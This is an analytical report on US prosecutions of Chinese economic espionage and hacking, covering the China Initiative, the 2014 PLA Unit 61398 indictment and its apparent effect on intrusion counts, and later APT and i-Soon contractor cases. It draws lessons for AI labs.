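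The company also has to let outsiders examine what it wants to hide, because the two sides will argue in court over whether the stolen files were trade secrets. Judges can seal documents and close parts of a hearing, as happened with Trenchant's evidence about its losses, but lawyers, experts and perhaps jurors will still see material that the company previously showed only to its own staff.

The victim also hands control of the case to prosecutors, who decide whom to charge, what deal to offer and when to stop. In the Pangang case, which concerned DuPont's secrets, they gave up a week after the trial finally began, according to Armbrust. A company that brings its own suit or settles privately with a former employee can decide when to stop, and can concentrate on getting the files back. A victim may also worry that a criminal case will hurt its business in China.

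Each private settlement may make sense for the company, but potential thieves learn nothing from it. Colleagues who see someone leave suddenly, with no charges and no explanation, may conclude that the only penalty for theft is losing the job.

### What the China Initiative prosecuted

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative to find and prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. By Becker's formula, this was a reasonable way to deter theft because it aimed to raise the probability of punishment without changing the maximum sentences.

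The department justified the focus on China by saying that 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. MIT Technology Review quotes Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, calling the theft "one of the largest transfers of wealth in human history". The 80 per cent figure is plausible for section 1831, which covers only theft that benefits foreign governments. Kim found that 46 per cent of all EEA cases involved a beneficiary in China, including private companies, and 42 per cent involved an American beneficiary.

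Trade secret cases did not surge under the China Initiative. The treatise lists eleven EEA prosecutions in 2018 and nine in 2019, the programme's first full year. Kim counted only three in the first nine months of 2020 and attributes the low number to the pandemic. The Washington Times reported in October 2019 that prosecutions were rising as a matter of policy, but the growth must have come mostly from other charges.

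In 2021 the journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built a database of the programme's 77 known cases, because the department had published no full list or definition. Only 19 cases included a charge under the EEA, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had not disclosed a Chinese post or grant. The rest included hacking charges against people in China, export offences and fraud. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open or involved people whom American police could not arrest.

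Kim also found that most charges under the Initiative did not allege an attempt to steal anything. In later work on the professors' cases, Rowe found that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage, although almost all were convicted of some crime. Universities were an unlikely place to find trade secrets, because professors build their careers by publishing their findings. Only 3 per cent of the EEA cases in Kim's data involved theft from academic or government research institutions.

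Two of the best-known cases ended without a conviction. A judge acquitted Anming Hu in September 2021 because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to deceive NASA, according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped grant fraud charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, after 371 days.

### Fear without much to deter

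The National Institutes of Health sent letters about hundreds of mostly Chinese American professors who had taken part in a Chinese recruitment scheme. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, approved of the letters' deterrent effect. Kim quotes him as saying "you want a little bit of fear out there".

Fear of prosecution deters theft only if people believe that stealing makes punishment much more likely. Suppose 5 per cent of thieves face charges, but so do 2 per cent of similar people who steal nothing. Stealing then raises a person's risk of being charged by only three percentage points. Prosecuting innocent people can therefore weaken the deterrent, even though it makes everyone more afraid.

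This may have happened in trade secret cases as well. Kim found that 25 per cent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of anything beyond false statements and similar offences, against 11 per cent of those with Western names. For defendants of Asian descent whom Kim counted as American citizens, the figure was one in three. Kim calls these people "possibly" innocent, which is fair, because prosecutors sometimes drop cases for reasons other than innocence. The study also inferred ethnicity from names and assumed defendants were citizens unless official documents identified them as foreign.

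The 2015 arrest of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist, illustrates the problem, although it predates the Initiative. About a dozen armed agents came to his house, and prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The design turned out to be for a different device that was already public, and the prosecutors dropped the charges.

Kim's 2018 study suggests that prosecutors charge some Asian American suspects too early, either because they fear the suspect will flee or because ambiguous evidence fits their idea of a spy. Defenders of the Justice Department reply that Beijing deliberately recruits people of Chinese descent, so a focus on Chinese theft will catch more of them. Both explanations could be true, but recruitment doesn't explain why cases against Chinese defendants fail more often, even if it explains why there are more of them.

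### The department's own review

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, reviewed the programme and ended it in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, and that the Chinese government posed a serious threat. But he concluded that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful belief that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. His division would supervise academic cases more closely and check whether each had a real connection to national or economic security.

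ASEE Prism (2022) reported that the Justice Department kept prosecuting economic espionage and trade secret theft. By then the China Initiative label had become a handicap in court, and in two cases prosecutors asked judges to ban any mention of it because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy.

### The effect on researchers

The best survey evidence comes from Yu Xie and colleagues, who questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States, though many of them may never do so. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the Initiative, helped organise the survey, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

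NextShark reports that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. The Initiative cannot explain all of this increase, since the comparison starts eight years before it began. Over this period, China was also spending more on research, and there were more Chinese scientists in the United States who could leave. The pandemic and worsening relations between the countries probably contributed too. The Initiative may well have driven some people out, but two annual totals are not enough to tell how many.

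American AI labs employ many researchers born in China, so this harm matters to them directly. A researcher who leaves legally carries away years of knowledge and may join a Chinese competitor. Wrongful prosecutions also make theft harder to detect. Kim argues that punishing innocent scientists for mistakes in interviews discourages loyal people from talking to the FBI. An outsider's tip exposed Ding, and people who expect investigators to treat them as suspects may be slower to offer such tips.

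### Attempts to bring it back

Some members of Congress wanted the programme restored. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed telling the Justice Department to "reestablish an office" to counter Chinese espionage and influence (quoted by Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress who opposed it). The committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 that September (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Congress removed the instruction in January 2026. By then more than 1,000 academics and over 80 organisations had signed a letter against it (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2026, *Community Victory*). A separate bill in Congress would set up a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the Justice Department.

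Some lawyers think the China Initiative has already resumed under no official name. Seth (2026), in *China Initiative 2.0*, reported in June that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, had described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Most had not led to charges. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reported that another lawyer at the event where Fisher spoke said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement because it attracts less attention. These are impressions from lawyers who represent people under investigation, so they may overstate the trend, but official counts of prosecutions would miss it because they exclude civil cases and investigations that have not led to charges.

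Some of the criminal cases that have followed do not involve trade secrets. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in custody for smuggling bacterial samples, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported. Federal prosecutors' priorities in Silicon Valley are closer to the Initiative's original purpose. Craig Missakian, the US attorney there, named trade secret theft and economic espionage by foreign adversaries among his top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026).

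A bill introduced in July 2026 would make economic espionage easier to prove by treating every company based in a "foreign adversary" country as an instrument of that country's government, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who wrote the bill, says China has no private companies.

The change could have decided Ding's case, because he was already talking to a private Beijing start-up when he copied the files. It would also treat an engineer who wants a better job in Shanghai the same as one who works for Chinese intelligence. It would not help companies notice a theft.

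### Whether theft fell

There is no good evidence that the Initiative reduced theft. The number of cases cannot settle the question, because it depends not only on how much theft occurs but also on how hard the FBI looks, how well thieves hide, and what else prosecutors are working on. For example, the treatise's list drops to three cases in 2016 and climbs back to eight in 2017, but theft itself is unlikely to have more than halved and then recovered within two years.

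Public lists of incidents have the same weakness, because indictments are one of the main ways the public hears about spying. A campaign of prosecutions could lengthen such lists even while it discouraged theft. CSIS acknowledges that its list is incomplete.

The share of EEA defendants of Chinese descent more than tripled after 2009. Kim says this could reflect a real increase in theft for China or a decision to look for it, and the court records don't show which. Tariffs, export controls and better corporate security arrived in the same years as the Initiative, so even a reliably measured fall in theft would be hard to credit to prosecutors.

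Companies could use their own logs to help test whether prosecutions deter theft. They could compare how often departing employees copied large numbers of files before and after a well-publicised prosecution, and check whether staff who had heard about the case behaved differently. The logs would record at least some thefts that never reach court.

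## PLA Unit 61398: the 2014 indictment and the dispute over whether hacking fell because of it

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for hacking five American companies and a trade union. It had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with this kind of theft. Ten years later none of the five had stood trial. Yet detected Chinese break-ins began to fall within months of the announcement, and by 2016 they were down by about 90 per cent.

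Supporters of the charges treat that decline in hacking as evidence that an indictment can restrain a state even when police cannot arrest anyone. But much else was changing in the Chinese military at the time, and by early 2018 researchers were reporting that theft had increased again.

### What the officers allegedly took

Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui served in Unit 61398, a Shanghai unit of the PLA's signals intelligence department. Mandiant, an American security company, had already exposed the unit in February 2013. Its report named Wang, who went by "UglyGorilla" online, according to Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be*. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) recounts that some of the hackers had carelessly logged in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's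 hacking network.

The victims all had business or a dispute with China when the hackers attacked them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

| Victim | Dealings with China | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear plants there | Designs for pipes and their supports and layout; executives' emails about a Chinese partner |
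| SolarWorld | Trade case over cheap Chinese solar products | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production, and its lawyers' advice |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers, including those controlling entry to buildings |
| Allegheny Technologies | Joint venture and trade dispute with a state-owned steel company | Login details of almost every employee |
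| United Steelworkers union | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
| Alcoa | New partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the partnership |

Only the Westinghouse designs and perhaps some of SolarWorld's production data resemble the technical secrets of an AI lab. Most of the rest would have helped a Chinese company negotiate or fight a trade case.

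Each officer faces the same 31 counts: 23 for hacking, six for aggravated identity theft, one for economic espionage and one for theft of trade secrets. That balance makes sense because so much of what they took was email and passwords.

David Hickton, then the US attorney in Pittsburgh, had to win over the victims before he could bring the case. In CyberWire's *10 years on* (2024), he estimated he spent a thousand hours with their executives, boards and lawyers, who worried about their business and the safety of their staff. He kept the victims apart until three days before the announcement, partly because he feared one of them would back out. None of the Justice Department colleagues he asked would sign the indictment with him.

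### China's response and the five officers since

China's foreign ministry said the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" and accused the United States of large-scale hacking of its own. *Attribution by Indictment* (Keitner, 2019) reports that Beijing also sent the American ambassador a formal protest and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues. This response was milder than Hickton had feared. He had thought China might seize American companies, imprison Americans or start a trade war.

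VOA (2014) reported that Attorney General Eric Holder said he hoped Beijing would let the officers face an American jury. Two weeks later, NDTV found no sign that China would even consider extraditing them, and noted that there was no practical way to arrest them outside China without other governments' help.

Hickton said in 2024 that people still asked him when he would bring the five men to Pittsburgh for trial. The charges have presumably kept them from visiting the United States or countries that might hand them over. There is no public evidence that their careers suffered.

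### FireEye's count of break-ins

The best public data on what happened next comes from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. *Redline Drawn*, its June 2016 report, covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. The report counts 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, defining a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 hit American organisations and 80 hit organisations in 25 other countries.

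FireEye charted the number of active compromises each month but did not print the values. Some of the values appear in coverage of the study by MIT Technology Review, China Digital Times (*Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats*, 2016, quoting the Washington Post) and FCW (*Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*).

| Month | Active compromises | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
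| February 2013 | More than 60 | China Digital Times |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2016 | "A handful" | China Digital Times |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | FCW |

In the month before the indictment, the count was about as high as it had been at any time since early 2013. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014.

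FireEye apparently counted each compromise in every month it was active, not only the month it began. The 262 compromises over 40 months average fewer than seven new ones a month, but the chart reaches 70 because intruders often stayed in a network for months. The count could therefore fall because hackers broke in less often or because victims removed them sooner.

Chinese groups continued to hack companies. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of them break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. FCW compares those 13 with the 60 to 70 groups FireEye was tracking in 2013. This comparison overstates the decline, because other Chinese groups were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region during the same months.

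In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see the groups take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and packaged files about navigation software, probably to send them out. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another seems to have switched from American targets to ones in Taiwan, India and Japan, but it still used hacked American servers, presumably to launch its attacks.

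### What a security company can and cannot see

FireEye's data came from investigations for hacked clients, a monitoring service and its own detection software, so the company could not see networks where it had no customers or sensors. It acknowledged that its view varied by region, but considered the data reasonably representative of Chinese activity. It could often tell that someone had entered a network, but not always what they took, and rarely who later used the stolen material.

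The counts for the most recent months are also the least reliable, because victims can take years to notice an intruder. In May 2015, Penn State University disclosed that Chinese hackers had been inside its engineering school's computers for more than two years, according to a news report quoted in Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue*. FireEye published its figures for May 2016 only a month later, so it probably missed some ongoing intrusions. Late detection could make the 2016 counts too low, but it is much less likely to explain a decline already visible in 2014.

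The count also depends on recognising who was behind each break-in. If a known group replaced its tools and servers, or a new group took over its work, FireEye might not have connected the break-ins with China.

There are still good reasons to believe the decline was real. National Security Agency director Michael Rogers told Congress in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had gone down, and CIA director John Brennan later said much the same. Their agencies have sources that a private company lacks. FireEye also had little reason to invent a decline that was bad for its business. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

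### The Obama–Xi agreement and the threat of sanctions

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on hacking. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

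The promise covered only hacking, so a Chinese agency could pay an insider to carry files out of a building without breaking the promise. Its use of the word "knowingly" also gave either government a defence if hackers seemed to be acting on their own. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recalled Xi saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

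The agreement also left both countries free to steal technology for military or intelligence purposes. FireEye observed that hackers often take technology with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation technology, and that nobody can tell which use was intended without seeing what is done with the data. Stolen model weights would raise the same difficulty, because a government could say it wanted them for defence even if a company later built products on them.

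Obama put pressure on Beijing before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015. On 1 April he signed an order allowing sanctions for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called trade secret theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

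Six days later, Xi told a group of chief executives that his government would not engage in or support commercial theft, according to Fortune's *Evidence of China's State-Supported Hacking Grows* (2015). Obama announced the agreement without imposing the sanctions, but said he would keep the option open while he waited to see whether China kept its promise.

### Did the indictment or the threat of sanctions cause the fall?

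FireEye's count had dropped from about 70 to about 10 by the start of September 2015, and it later fell below five. Roughly nine-tenths of the decline therefore came before the two presidents reached their agreement. The agreement cannot have caused most of the decline, though it may have helped keep the count low afterward.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi vows to pursue corrupt officials of every rank |
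| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| May 2014 | The United States charges the five officers |
| Mid-2014 | Detected break-ins begin to fall |
| January 2015 | China puts 16 senior officers under investigation for corruption |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
| September 2015 | Break-ins are down to about 10 a month; Obama and Xi reach their agreement |
| December 2015 | China creates a new force that takes in most of its military hackers |

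The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline, which began most of a year before Obama signed the order, though the threat could have accelerated it. FireEye told Reuters that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015 (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). Another possible reason for that drop, which FireEye suggested in its study, is that Beijing wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery just before Xi's visit. The threat probably explains Xi's promise better than it explains the decline in hacking.

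The dates fit the indictment much better. Current and former American officials told the Washington Post that the PLA began dismantling its economic espionage operations in the months after the charges, and that its leaders reviewed the military's hacking with Xi's approval. Another unnamed official described "a very significant decrease", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China's Military Has Reduced Cyber Espionage Attacks* (2015).

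These officials may have been defending their own government's policy, but they persuaded at least one doubter. In 2014, the legal scholar Benjamin Wittes had wondered whether the indictment was just sophisticated public relations. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, quoted the Post's account at length and called the indictment a possible way forward, though he could not see why the charges bothered Chinese officials so much.

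Publicity alone does not seem to have reduced the hacking. Mandiant had exposed the same unit in February 2013, 15 months before the indictment, and slightly more break-ins were detected that September than in the month of its report. Formal charges by a government may have carried more weight than a company's report. Another possible explanation for the difference is that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about America's own spying in mid-2013, which FireEye thinks eased the pressure on Beijing.

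At Washington's request, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers, in June 2014. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), later reporting suggests that Chinese officials took the arrest even more seriously than the indictment. The two events came so close together that monthly counts cannot separate their effects.

### Changes inside the Chinese military

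Some PLA officers may have been hacking on the side. The American officials quoted by the Post said that officers had been selling stolen information to companies, and that their superiors cracked down on this after the indictment. But Xi had been campaigning against corruption since January 2013, and FireEye's count stayed high for more than a year afterward. The campaign therefore cannot explain the timing of the decline unless something drew attention to the hackers in 2014, which the indictment may have done. In that case, the crackdown would be how the indictment reduced hacking, not a separate explanation for the decline.

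The evidence for freelancing is weaker than it sounds. According to the indictment, Huang did programming work for a state-owned steel company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on its industry. MIT Technology Review cites this as a possible example of work that Beijing had not approved. But prosecutors alleged that Unit 61398 assigned Huang the work, which would make it at least the unit's business rather than one officer's private job.

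Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the 2015 agreement, thinks American exposure of Chinese hacking helped Xi more than it coerced him. On this account, the indictment showed China's leaders what their own units were doing, and Xi used the information to tighten his control. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, points out that the penalties America had imposed or threatened were not very large. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, had similarly suggested that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what everyone else was doing.

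The indictment could then have worked without frightening any of the officers, because their superiors stopped giving the orders.

Xi's reorganisation of the military is harder to judge. China created the Strategic Support Force, which took in most of the PLA's hackers, on 31 December 2015, when the count was already very low. Moving so many people could have kept it low. Mike Oppenheim, a FireEye manager, told FCW that the upheaval might have caused an "administrative lull". Xi had started to centralise control earlier, setting up a group under his own leadership to oversee internet security in February 2014 and a military research centre for cyber intelligence that June. Those dates fit the start of the decline nearly as well as the indictment does, but neither step was an order to stop stealing from companies.

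James Lewis of the think tank CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping its promise because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. He thought that China as a whole lost little by giving up commercial hacking, although some companies and military units lost a great deal. Lewis had earlier said that the indictment had a big effect, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two explanations.

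If this is right, it should reassure AI companies only a little. Beijing may have been willing to stop stealing solar companies' price lists, especially if officers were selling them for their own profit. It would have much more reason to keep stealing the weights of a leading AI model, and top leaders would probably have approved an operation that important.

### Better hidden, or moved to another agency?

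The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, who has written a book on Chinese cyber policy, believes they used to collect huge amounts of data and sort through it later, then switched to more selective theft. Fewer and less noticeable break-ins would lower FireEye's count even if hackers still stole the most valuable secrets. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, found it plausible that Beijing had told its hackers to be less obvious.

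Better concealment fits the timing of the decline in observed hacking, because the indictment gave hackers a new reason to hide. FireEye saw one group replace many of its tools after a report exposed one of its favourites in late 2014, but it found no coordinated change in methods across the groups. Concealment also does not easily explain why American intelligence agencies, which do not rely on company networks alone, saw less activity too. It probably accounts for part of the decline, though all of this evidence would miss the hackers who hid best.

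The last possibility is that the work passed from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, which would have made the 2015 promise hollow. *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* (Mattis, 2015) treats this as the worst case. American companies had traced PLA hacking to individual officers, while the MSS had mostly escaped exposure and could hire contractors whom Beijing could disown.

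Much of that scenario has proved correct. In late 2015, officials and private analysts told the Post that the MSS was still conducting significant commercial espionage. Hinck and Maurer list two later American indictments that cover the years when hacking had supposedly fallen. One accuses employees of Boyusec, a company that researchers have linked to the MSS, of hacking between 2011 and 2017. The other accuses two hackers of working with the MSS from 2006 to 2018.

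Those dates suggest that the MSS had been stealing from companies all along and carried on when the PLA withdrew, rather than simply taking over from it. An AI company that the MSS was targeting in 2015 would have gained little from the PLA's retreat.

The indictment therefore probably contributed to a real withdrawal by the PLA, mainly by giving Xi a reason to rein in units that were embarrassing China for little national benefit. The threat of sanctions then added pressure, and the reorganisation helped keep hacking low. How much each contributed is a guess. Mattis warned at the time that these causes could reinforce one another and would be hard to separate, and Keitner still considered the question open in 2019.

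Monthly counts for each country would have helped show whether the indictment caused the decline. If American charges were the main cause, break-ins should have fallen further in the United States than in Europe, whereas a purge or reorganisation inside the PLA should have reduced them in both places. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries but did not publish monthly figures for each.

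### When large-scale theft returned

According to Hinck and Maurer, American researchers began reporting more Chinese hacking for trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018, and some attributed the increase to the MSS's larger role. Measured from mid-2014, the lull had lasted a little over three years, but hacking was near its lowest level for only about the last two.

In March 2018 a report by the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to hack American companies for their secrets, and the Trump administration used this finding to justify tariffs. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, noted that the report had rather limited evidence of theft after 2015. Most of the cases it described were older, including those of Westinghouse and SolarWorld. The US government made a stronger case that December, when it charged the two hackers linked to the MSS and formally accused China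 for the first time of breaking the 2015 agreement.

McClatchy's *China Ramps Up Hacking of US High Tech Companies* (2018) suggested two possible reasons why the hacking returned: the growing trade dispute, which would have made good relations with Washington less valuable to Beijing, and the completion of the PLA's reorganisation of its hackers. Both fit the idea that the earlier decline depended on temporary conditions. The charges against the five officers had not changed, so whatever effect they once had was no longer enough to prevent the hacking.

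Opinion of the 2014 charges has since cooled. Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in Lawfare in December 2018 that the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers had failed, and a later article on the same site said the PLA case had brought a temporary reprieve at best. Hickton still defends the case. He regards Xi's promise as a far better result than five guilty pleas would have been, and says most commentators believe the promise basically held for a time.

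The PLA itself kept hacking American companies. In February 2020, prosecutors charged four more of its alleged members over a 2017 break-in at the credit-reporting company Equifax that exposed the personal data of about 145 million Americans, according to OODA Loop's *What is our China Cyber Indictment Endgame*. The break-in came three years after the FBI put five PLA officers on wanted posters.

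## Hackers who stay in China: from the APT10 charges to the i-Soon contractors

None of the five PLA officers charged in 2014 stood trial, but American prosecutors have kept charging hackers in China. Many of those they now charge are contractors who sell their services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A contractor can turn down a job more easily than an officer can refuse an order, so the threat of prosecution should deter contractors more.

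Leaked messages from i-Soon, one of these companies, give a rare view of how such people react to charges. In September 2020 its chief executive joked about acquaintances whom the FBI had just put on its wanted list, and i-Soon later did business with them. In March 2025 prosecutors announced charges against him too.

### The charges since 2017

Security researchers label many hacking groups with a number and the prefix APT, for "advanced persistent threat". These are the main cases:

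| Announced | Accused | Alleged hacking |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Three employees of the security company Boyusec (APT3) | Trade secrets from Siemens, Trimble and Moody's Analytics |
| December 2018 | Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, working with the MSS (APT10) | Companies that run computer systems for other businesses, and those companies' clients |
| February 2020 | Four members of the PLA | Personal data and trade secrets from Equifax |
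| September 2020 | Three officers of the company Chengdu 404 (APT41) | More than 100 companies |
| July 2021 | Three men linked to state security in Hainan province, and a contractor (APT40) | A campaign from 2009 to 2018 |
| March 2024 | Seven hackers linked to state security in Hubei province (APT31) | Critics of China, politicians and companies |
| March 2025 | Eight i-Soon staff, two police officers and two freelance hackers (APT27) | Dissidents, governments, news organisations and technology companies |

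*The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) reports that prosecutors charged the Boyusec employees after China gave "no meaningful response" to a request for help. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state of anything, despite Boyusec's links to the Ministry of State Security. The company disbanded a month after the charges became public.

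The APT10 case was much more confrontational. Twelve American allies issued statements condemning China, and Courthouse News' *US Charges 2 as Chinese Cyberattacks Draw Global Censure* (2018) reported that both defendants were still at large. The group could reach many clients of a computer services supplier by breaking into the supplier, and an AI lab that relies on outside suppliers faces the same risk.

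The three Chengdu 404 officers had been with the company since about May 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment*. If so, they joined at about the time Washington charged the PLA officers. In the APT40 case, prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and several countries formally accused China of malicious hacking on the same day (Mind Matters, 2021).

The Equifax charges are harder to defend as a stand against commercial theft. Webster (2020) thought the charges relied on a very broad definition of economic espionage, since the hackers mostly took data on 147 million Americans. Robert Williams, in *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, adds that the US government has not promised to stop collecting such data. After China stole the personnel files of 22 million Americans in 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence,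 said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did."

### What i-Soon sold

Wu Haibo, a former member of China's first hacktivist group, founded i-Soon in Shanghai in 2010, according to Fortune (2025). Its main customers were branches of the MSS and of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. The company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus a fee for analysing the contents. Its revenue reached tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025.

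Some of the hacks were commissioned. In September 2017, a police officer in Shenzhen allegedly asked i-Soon for the internet addresses of people in China who had visited the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party. i-Soon had already broken into the site, and it sold the police a spreadsheet.

i-Soon carried out other hacks before it had a buyer. In July 2022 its employees stole emails from the New York State Assembly and then offered them to several MSS offices. To attract a buyer, they used a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to one of the Assembly's representatives.

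Most of the alleged victims were foreign ministries, news organisations and critics of the Chinese government. The alleged victim most like an AI lab was an American research university, where i-Soon employees got into at least 21 accounts in early 2020. Prosecutors charged the ten defendants with conspiring to commit computer intrusion and wire fraud, but with neither EEA offence.

Some of the attacks failed. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, who had by then left i-Soon, allegedly sent links to fake sign-in pages to about 63 email accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency. Four years of American indictments had not discouraged the attempt, but it failed, partly because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. i-Soon sold tools that could sometimes get around this protection.

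The two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, should worry an AI company more. The Justice Department alleges that they and their partners stole data from American technology companies, defence contractors, law firms and universities between 2013 and 2024, and sold it to customers, only some of whom had ties to the Chinese state. Zhou sold some of the data Yin stole through i-Soon. Risky Bulletin's *US indicts i-Soon and APT27 hackers* reports that in 2013 Yin told an associate he wanted to "break into a big target" so he could afford a car.

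Hackers like these could steal from an AI lab without orders from Beijing and look for a buyer later. A promise like the one Xi made in 2015 would restrain them only if the police or the MSS stopped buying from them, and even then they might find other customers.

All twelve people were at large when the Justice Department announced the charges. The US government offered up to $10 million for information about the i-Soon defendants and up to $2 million each for Yin and Zhou. The FBI also seized i-Soon's main website address and servers that Yin and Zhou had used.

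### "Verified by the FBI"

In February 2024 someone anonymously posted more than 500 of i-Soon's files online, including contracts and employees' chat messages. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) concludes that they are almost certainly genuine, because two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press and the technical details match earlier attacks.

In these messages, according to Lyngaas in *US officials combing leaked documents from Chinese tech firm for clues*, Wu shared a September 2020 news article about the latest additions to the FBI's list of most wanted hackers. Four people on the list were in the same WeChat group as Wu, who jokingly suggested celebrating that they had been "verified by the FBI".

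The message alone is weak evidence, because people joke about things that frighten them and nobody had yet charged Wu. The companies' later actions are stronger evidence. Chinese court records show that i-Soon developed business relations with the wanted group after the charges. The Record reports that Chengdu 404 later sued i-Soon over a contract, which suggests that the indictment had not put Chengdu 404 out of business or made it afraid to draw attention to itself in a Chinese court.

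Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's staff "understood that their hacking could result in U.S. sanctions and criminal charges" and kept hacking into 2023. Tyler's point that people respond to the risk they perceive applies here, since the staff apparently knew the risk and thought it was worth taking.

Prosecutors indicted Yin in 2017 and again in 2023 but kept both indictments secret, so he did not know about the charges. Secrecy makes an arrest more likely because the accused may travel without suspecting anything, but secret charges cannot deter the person they name. Prosecutors say Yin went on to take part in a hack of the US Treasury in late 2024.

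The leak probably hurt i-Soon more than American law did. Risky Bulletin quotes an assessment by the newsletter Natto Thoughts that i-Soon was still operating but had more trouble winning contracts because the leak had damaged its reputation. Its customers were Chinese security agencies, which presumably care more about whether a contractor can keep secrets than whether the FBI wants to arrest its staff. Even so, Recorded Future saw two of the hacking groups connected with i-Soon set up new servers and web addresses within about a month of the leak.

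### Ninety-three people charged, about six arrested

Between 2014 and 2019, American prosecutors made public at least 24 cases against foreign hackers and online propagandists with known or suspected state backing, according to a count by Hinck and Maurer. The cases named 93 people, and police had arrested about 6 per cent of them. Seven cases were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean.

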